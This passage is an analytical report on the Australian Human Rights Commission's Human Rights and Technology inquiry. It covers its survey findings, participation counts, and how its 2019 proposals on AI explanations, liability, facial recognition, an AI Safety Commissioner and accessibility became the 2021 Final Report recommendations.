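| Thought it very or quite important to be able to appeal | 87% |
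| Would trust automated government decisions more with safeguards such as human checks, limits on sharing personal information or stronger human rights laws | 41–48%, depending on the safeguard |

The most useful finding was that older people, people without paid work and people on lower incomes were least likely to know that government used AI in this way, although according to Technology Decisions they were more likely to be subject to such decisions. People cannot write to an inquiry about a system they do not know exists, so submissions alone would have underrepresented these groups. The survey reached some of them, but as an online poll it could not reach people who were offline.

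The large majorities for reasons and appeals are less informative than they look. Chance does not explain them, since a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But the survey did not ask whether people would accept slower decisions or higher public spending in return, and hardly anyone would turn down an explanation without such trade-offs. The 85, 87 and 88 per cent figures also concern government decisions, so they are weak evidence about what people want from banks or employers.

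The answers on trust fit the Commission's argument less well. In the Commission's *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021), issued when it released the Final Report, Santow called transparency, accountability and independent oversight the best way to rebuild trust in AI. Yet fewer than half of respondents said any one of these safeguards would make them trust automated government decisions more. Some may have already trusted the government, while others may have doubted that any safeguard would work. People can have good reason to want a right of appeal even if it doesn't increase their trust.

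### A simulated electricity company

The Commission's other new evidence was a technical paper on algorithmic bias, which can occur when an AI system's design or training data leads it to treat some people unfairly. The Commission announced the paper on 24 November 2020 in *New tools for fairer AI* (2020). It had worked on the paper with Data61, the consumer organisations CHOICE and the Consumer Policy Research Centre, and Gradient Institute, a non-profit that researches ethical AI.

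Caetano and Simpson-Young, who co-wrote the paper, explain that the team simulated an electricity retailer that used an AI tool to decide which products to offer customers and on what terms. The team trained the tool on fictional historical data, examined several ways bias could arise, and gave technical guidance on removing it. Caetano and Simpson-Young also argue that companies have commercial reasons to address bias. A bank with a biased system could lose good customers to its competitors and face claims under discrimination law, and a consistent pattern of bias would be easier for consumer groups or government to detect.

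A simulation suits this problem because researchers who invent the customers can decide what is true of them and then check whether the tool treats them fairly. A real company can seldom check this because it may never learn how a customer it turned away would have behaved. The simulation showed that bias could arise in an ordinary business and that developers could address it. It could not show how many Australian companies had biased systems, how many customers they had harmed, or whether a court would find a particular difference in treatment unlawful.

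The paper came out about seven months after the April submissions, so those submitters could not comment on it. It was mainly practical guidance for businesses. It also drew on organisations already involved in the inquiry. Data61 supported the project, CHOICE had answered the Issues Paper, and the Consumer Policy Research Centre had replied to all three consultation papers.

### How many people took part

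Information Access Group's *Human Rights and Technology report* gives project-wide totals of 291 written submissions, 725 consultation participants and 2,149 survey respondents. The submissions are the easiest to check because the Commission numbered them and its Final Report lists the non-confidential ones.

| Paper | Highest number | Named submissions | Confidential submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
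| Issues Paper | 119 | 104 | 14 |
| White Paper | 63 | 56 | 7 |
| Discussion Paper | 108 | 98 | 10 |
| Total | 290 | 258 | 31 |

The highest submission numbers add up to 290, and the named and confidential submissions add up to 289. The reported total of 291, which is one or two higher, therefore covers both rounds, including the White Paper. It counts submissions rather than different people or organisations. At least nine organisations, including Access Now, the Law Council and the Allens Hub, answered all three papers, while the joint submission from the five civil liberties groups counts as one.

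The figure of 725 is harder to verify, because the Final Report does not list the people who attended roundtables or gave interviews. The figure probably covers both rounds, like the submissions, but it is unclear whether someone who attended two events counts twice.

The survey total of 2,149 is 1,091 more than the number of respondents to the July 2020 poll, which was 1,058. The difference is about the size of another poll, so the Commission may have added two surveys together, although its May 2021 release refers to only "a national survey". The 85, 87 and 88 per cent figures are based only on the 1,058 respondents.

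## How the proposals changed before the Final Report

The Commission split some proposals in two, dropped others, and turned several of its lettered questions into recommendations, so the increase from 29 proposals to 38 recommendations does not mean that it asked for more. The table compares the main proposals, as worded in the Australian Human Rights Commission's submission form, with the recommendations listed in *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021).

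| Subject | 2019 | 2021 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy | Proposal 1 | Recommendation 1 | Became part of a strategy the government was already writing |
| Inquiry into ethical frameworks | Proposal 2 | None | Dropped |
| Law reform inquiry into AI decisions | Proposal 3 | None | Dropped |
| Right to sue over serious invasions of privacy | Proposal 4 | Recommendation 21 | None |
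| Telling people that AI was used | Proposal 5 | Recommendations 3 and 10 | Separate duties for government and companies |
| Checks before government uses AI | Proposal 6 | Recommendation 2 | Human rights assessment replaced cost-benefit analysis |
| Explanations | Proposals 7 and 8, Question B | Recommendations 5, 6 and 13 | Firm for government, much weaker for companies |
| Liability | Proposal 10 | Recommendation 11 | Falls on whoever makes the decision |
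| Facial recognition | Proposal 11 | Recommendations 19 and 20 | Wider |
| Lead body for AI | Proposal 19 | Recommendations 22 and 23 | More guidance, no "national leadership role" |
| Audio description and captions | Proposal 22 | Recommendation 27 | Fewer described hours, firmer captioning target |
| Cheaper broadband | Proposal 24 | Recommendation 33 | From a study to a discount |

### Explanations for AI decisions

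In 2019 the Commission treated government and companies alike. Under Proposal 7, anyone who would have been entitled to an explanation of a decision made without AI could demand two explanations if AI was used, one that a lay person could understand and one that an expert could check. Under Proposal 8, nobody should use a system that could not reasonably explain its decisions where those decisions could infringe human rights. In Question B, the Commission asked whether the law should presume a decision unlawful when the person responsible gave no reasonable explanation.

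Proposal 8 divided the submitters. Farthing and colleagues list the Law Council, the Victorian Information Commissioner and the five civil liberties groups among its supporters, and Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Telstra, the Australian Academy of Science and the NSW Bar Association among its opponents. Amazon and Microsoft wanted to know what "reasonable" meant. Amazon, Telstra and the Academy feared the rule would hold back innovation. On Question B, the Commonwealth Bank and the Allens Hub objected that the law should be technologically neutral, treating a decision the same way whatever tool produced it. The Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Legal Service in Queensland supported the presumption.

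The Commission responded by treating government and companies separately. Under Recommendation 5, government should not make a decision if it cannot generate "reasons or a technical explanation" for the person affected. Under Recommendation 6, Parliament would confirm that an existing right to reasons still applies when an agency uses AI, and would add a right to a technical explanation on request. The Commission accepted that some forms of AI are difficult or impossible to explain, but did not think this excused a government from accounting for its decisions.

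Because of the word "or" in Recommendation 5, a system that produces only a technical explanation might satisfy it. Telstra and three other submitters had warned that technical information alone may do little to help people understand or challenge a decision. Recommendation 6 solves this problem only for people who already have a legal right to reasons.

Recommendation 6 would also define "decision" to include automated decisions, addressing a legal doubt about whether courts can review them. In the *Pintarich* case of 2018, a tax official had used a computer program to generate a letter about a man's tax debt. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision a court could review, because a decision required a "mental process of reaching a conclusion". On that reasoning, results reached with less human thought may be harder to challenge.

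For companies, Recommendation 13 applies when a court or regulator already has the power to order a company to produce information. If the company's technology made the order hard to follow, that would not be an excuse for refusing. If the company failed to comply for that reason, the court or regulator could draw an adverse inference, or assume that the missing information would have counted against the company. The Commission did not recommend a ban or a presumption of unlawfulness for companies.

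Farthing and colleagues argue that because companies seldom have to give reasons for their decisions, using AI should not by itself create a duty to do so. They also acknowledge "genuine commercial and technical obstacles". Victoria Legal Aid and the AI Now Institute had supported a more general right to reasons, because people have little power against a company whose system rejects them.

The compromise is consistent with technological neutrality, but the adverse inference can help people only after they start a case or persuade a regulator to investigate. If a bank's system refused someone a home loan, the bank would have to tell her under Recommendation 10 that it had used AI, but not why it refused her. Recommendation 12, which like Proposal 9 calls for research centres to prioritise explainable AI, might eventually make explanations easier to provide, but it puts no duty on the bank.

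### A ban that appears only in the executive summary

In the executive summary of the Final Report, Farthing and colleagues write that the Commission recommends legislation to prohibit companies from making decisions with "black box" AI, whose reasoning nobody can discern. Neither the numbered recommendations nor the chapter on companies proposes such a ban. The chapter describes this kind of AI as "unacceptable" in decisions that seriously affect people's rights, but it proposes the adverse inference as the remedy.

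The executive summary contains a second such promise, of a practical way for people to appeal to a body that can review companies' AI-informed decisions, but none of the 38 recommendations would create one. The separate summary report omits both measures from its text on the private sector, but a diagram in it still includes "No 'black box' AI" among the measures for companies.

The executive summary implies that the Commission wanted to outlaw a type of technology, but the list of recommendations includes no such ban. The list is more reliable because the detailed chapter supports it. The ban in the summary may be left over from an earlier draft.

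### Government's own use of AI

Under Proposal 6, the federal government would have carried out a cost-benefit analysis, with specific reference to human rights, before using an AI system to make decisions. It would also have consulted the public, and gone ahead only if the law expressly allowed the system and protected people's rights. Recommendation 2 replaced the cost-benefit analysis with a human rights impact assessment that legislation would require. Agencies would still have to consult the public, and also check whether the system complied with international human rights law, whether it automated any discretion, whether humans could review its decisions and whether legislation authorised it.

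Farthing and colleagues say that "most stakeholders" preferred a human rights assessment, but their notes cite three submissions for that view and four for cost-benefit analysis. One of the three came jointly from the five civil liberties groups, so the claim is true only if each group is counted separately. A better argument for the change is that cost-benefit analysis is a poor way to protect rights, because it could have let large savings outweigh harm to a small number of people.

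Recommendation 2 is weaker than Proposal 6 in one respect. Proposal 6 stated when government must not proceed, whereas Recommendation 2 lists what an assessment should examine without stating what government should do if the result is bad. Farthing and colleagues write in the chapter that government should proceed only if it is sufficiently confident that the system would not breach human rights, but a drafter working from the recommendation alone could miss that condition.

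The Commission had also asked, in Question D, how the law should bring human decision makers into the process. Its main answer was Recommendation 8, a right to "merits review" of any AI-informed government decision. In merits review, an independent tribunal reconsiders the case and can replace the original decision with its own, whereas a court in judicial review normally considers only whether the process was lawful. The Allens Hub, the AI Now Institute and the Castan Centre for Human Rights Law supported human review of this kind. The Commonwealth Bank, the Actuaries Institute and the NSW Information and Privacy Commission warned that human intervention can introduce errors as well as correct them.

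That warning is a good reason not to have an official approve every automated decision. It is a weaker reason to oppose appeals, which happen only when someone disputes the result. Many federal decisions already come with a right to merits review, so Recommendation 8 would change the law only for the rest. Farthing and colleagues allow for rare exceptions, such as national security.

However, Recommendation 8 conflicts with the Commission's own reasoning. Earlier in the Final Report, Farthing and colleagues argue that it would be "problematic" to create legal rights that depend on whether a decision involved AI, but the recommendation creates such a right. If an agency used AI for some applications and staff for others, a person rejected with the help of AI could go to a tribunal, while a person rejected by staff alone might have no such right.

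Government and companies would also have different duties to tell people about their use of AI. Several submitters, including the AI Now Institute and UTS, thought that notice alone would be of little use, and the Digital Industry Group warned of "notice fatigue". Recommendation 3 would therefore also require government to explain how to challenge the decision, but Recommendation 10 would not require this of companies.

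### Who is liable

Proposal 10 would have presumed that whoever "deploys" an AI system is legally liable for its use. Recommendation 11 would instead presume that the company or other legal person responsible for a decision is liable for it, however the decision is made. Either presumption could be rebutted in unusual cases.

The change addresses a concern that supporters and opponents shared. Developers did not want to be liable for uses of their products that they could not have foreseen. Under the new wording, a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is liable to the customer, and can then try to recover its losses from the developer. The customer does not have to work out which of them caused the error. This also partly provides the quick compensation that NSW Young Lawyers wanted in the first round, but without the insurance scheme or fund they proposed.

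Microsoft and others thought existing law was enough. Farthing and colleagues partly agree, writing that existing law would probably settle most disputes and that the presumption would clear up the remaining doubts. Their account of who supported the proposal is less reliable, because they list Amazon Web Services as both a supporter and an opponent, citing the same page of its submission each time.

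### Facial recognition

In Proposal 11, the Commission asked the federal government for a legal moratorium on facial recognition in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, until better laws were in place. Recommendations 19 and 20 were also addressed to state and territory governments, and covered other biometric technology, which can identify people by features such as their eyes or the way they walk. The Commission also extended the proposed moratorium to any use that posed a high risk to human rights, "such as in policing and law enforcement".

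The last addition matters because surveillance can affect people without leading to a decision about them. If police scan a crowd for one suspect, they make no formal decision about most of the people whose faces they check, so the original wording might not have covered them. The states also run most of Australia's policing, so a federal moratorium alone would have left large gaps.

Farthing and colleagues report that concern had kept growing since the Discussion Paper, especially about law enforcement, access to government services and surveillance by companies. In June 2020, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a national law grounded in human rights. These decisions weakened the argument that a pause was impractical, though the companies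 could reverse them.

The Commission asked for a "legal moratorium" in 2019 but only "a moratorium" in 2021. The new version is looser in this small respect, because a government might try to satisfy it with a policy instead of a statute.

The wider recommendations still would not have restricted state police forces' use of another technology that submitters had raised, programs that pick out likely offenders. Farthing and colleagues discuss one such program in New South Wales and cite the law firm Maurice Blackburn on the disproportionate number of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people it targeted. The moratorium would have covered such a program only if it used biometrics, and the compulsory impact assessment would have applied only to federal agencies.

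### Two inquiries that disappeared

Proposal 2 called for an independent inquiry into whether ethical frameworks for new technology worked. Some submitters, such as the Law Council and the Commonwealth Bank, thought the inquiry could bring order to the many competing codes. Others, including the researchers Weatherall and Caetano, feared it would distract from applying binding law.

The Commission dropped the general inquiry because newer research had made it less necessary. In 2020, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reviewed 47 sets of principles and found a wide gap between them and actual practice. An earlier experiment had found that telling software developers and students to consider a professional code of ethics had no observed effect on their decisions. Farthing and colleagues suggest that the AI Safety Commissioner could review particular frameworks instead, although Recommendation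 22 does not list this among the office's functions.

Proposal 3 was for the Australian Law Reform Commission to investigate how to make AI-informed decisions accountable and protect equality. None of the Final Report's 38 recommendations includes this inquiry. By then the Human Rights Commission had itself recommended many specific legal changes, which reduced the need for a general inquiry but left some hard questions open. For example, a system that never sees an applicant's race may still use their postcode as a substitute for it. The Final Report says that discrimination law may need reform to deal with this, but its chapter on discrimination recommends only that the government fund the Commission to write guidelines. Submitters had asked for guidance, and the Commission was well qualified to provide it. But an inquiry could have recommended how to change the law, which guidelines can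 only explain.

### Television and broadband

Recommendation 27 was longer than Proposal 22 but weaker on audio description, a spoken account of what is happening on screen for people who cannot see it. In the proposal, the Commission wanted at least 14 hours of audio description a week on each television channel, rising every year. Under the recommendation, a free-to-air broadcaster would have to provide 14 hours a week spread across its primary and secondary channels, rising to 21 hours by a date to be decided. A broadcaster with four channels would therefore have had to provide 56 hours a week under the proposal but only 14 under the recommendation. Subscription services would have to provide 14 hours for their main channels.

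By contrast, the Commission strengthened its captioning proposal. Proposal 22 would have required more captions each year but set no final target. In Recommendation 27, the Commission called for free-to-air broadcasters to caption everything on their primary and secondary channels within five years. It also recommended minimum requirements for streaming services and social media, which Proposal 22 had not covered.

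The Commission initially proposed that the National Broadband Network model the economics of a cheaper wholesale rate for financially vulnerable people with disability (Proposal 24). In the Final Report, it recommended that the company introduce a "reasonable" discount for this group, in consultation with them (Recommendation 33). It did not specify an amount, so people with disability would still have had to negotiate the size of the discount.

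### From a possible regulator to an AI Safety Commissioner

The idea of a lead body for AI changed more than any other in the inquiry. In 2018 the Commission asked what role, "if any", such an organisation should have. The White Paper then named it the Responsible Innovation Organisation and listed powers it might hold. By December 2019 the Commission had settled on an AI Safety Commissioner and had dropped most of the stronger powers.

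| Function | White Paper, January 2019 | Proposal 19, December 2019 | Recommendations 22 and 23, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel organisations to hand over information | Possible | Not included | Not included |
| Enforce standards and fine offenders | Possible | Not included | Not included |
| Certify products | Possible | Not included | Not included; a taskforce would advise on certification |
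| Decide complaints and order remedies | Possible | Not included | Not included |
| Advise government | Possible | Source of policy expertise | Independent expertise for policy makers |
| Publish codes or guidance | Possible | Not included | Guidance for government and companies |

The new name dropped "innovation", which Lindsay and colleagues had said would dominate the organisation's work. Under Proposal 19, the office would focus on preventing harm and protecting human rights. It would also build the capacity of existing regulators, monitor the use of AI and choose its own priorities.

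The Commission reasoned that Australia already had laws and regulators covering many decisions, but that the regulators were struggling to keep up with changes in the bodies they oversaw, so the new office should support them. A privacy or competition regulator could keep its legal powers and turn to the office for technical help. This would avoid two agencies investigating the same bank under different rules. However, the office could find a serious problem and have to wait for another agency to act.

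In the final version, the Commission no longer described the office as taking a "national leadership role" and left out the office's express power to set its own priorities. It added the guidance function, an advisory council and a duty to consider the effects of AI on vulnerable and marginalised people. That duty is about the closest the recommendations come to addressing the civil liberties groups' complaint about Indigenous peoples. None of the 38 recommendations mentions Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples, although the consulting firm PwC had asked for the national strategy to draw on their approaches to technology.

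Recommendation 23 also allowed government to place the office inside an existing body, which would make it cheaper and easier to set up. Six other recommendations gave the AI Safety Commissioner a further task, such as auditing government's use of AI or writing guidance on explanations, but five of them allowed another suitable body to do the work. Ministers could therefore reject the office without losing most of those tasks.

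Farthing and colleagues hoped that the office would help build public trust. The Commission's own survey suggests that safeguards can do so. The 41 to 48 per cent figures count only people who would have "a lot more" trust, and including those who would have "a little more" raises them to between 74 and 78 per cent. A 2020 Monash University survey, also cited in the Final Report, found that 87 per cent of 2,019 adults supported a new regulatory body for AI. That is evidence for a regulator, though, whereas the Commission was recommending an office that would mainly advise and assist other regulators.

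### Handover and release

Santow sent the Final Report to Attorney-General Christian Porter and Assistant Minister Amanda Stoker with a letter dated 1 March 2021, but the public did not see it until May. The timing mattered most for Recommendation 1. Proposal 1 had called for a separate national strategy on new technologies. By the time of the Final Report, the prime minister's department was preparing a Digital Australia Strategy and had asked for public comments in February, so the Commission decided to work through that process instead. Ministers received its advice before the strategy was settled, but people who wanted to cite the recommendations in their own comments had to wait for the release.

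Parliament has since created a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, the measure that the Human Rights Commission carried over word for word from its proposals. The right was enacted in the *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024* and took effect in June 2025. The Commission was not solely responsible for this, since the Australian Law Reform Commission had recommended such a right before the inquiry began.
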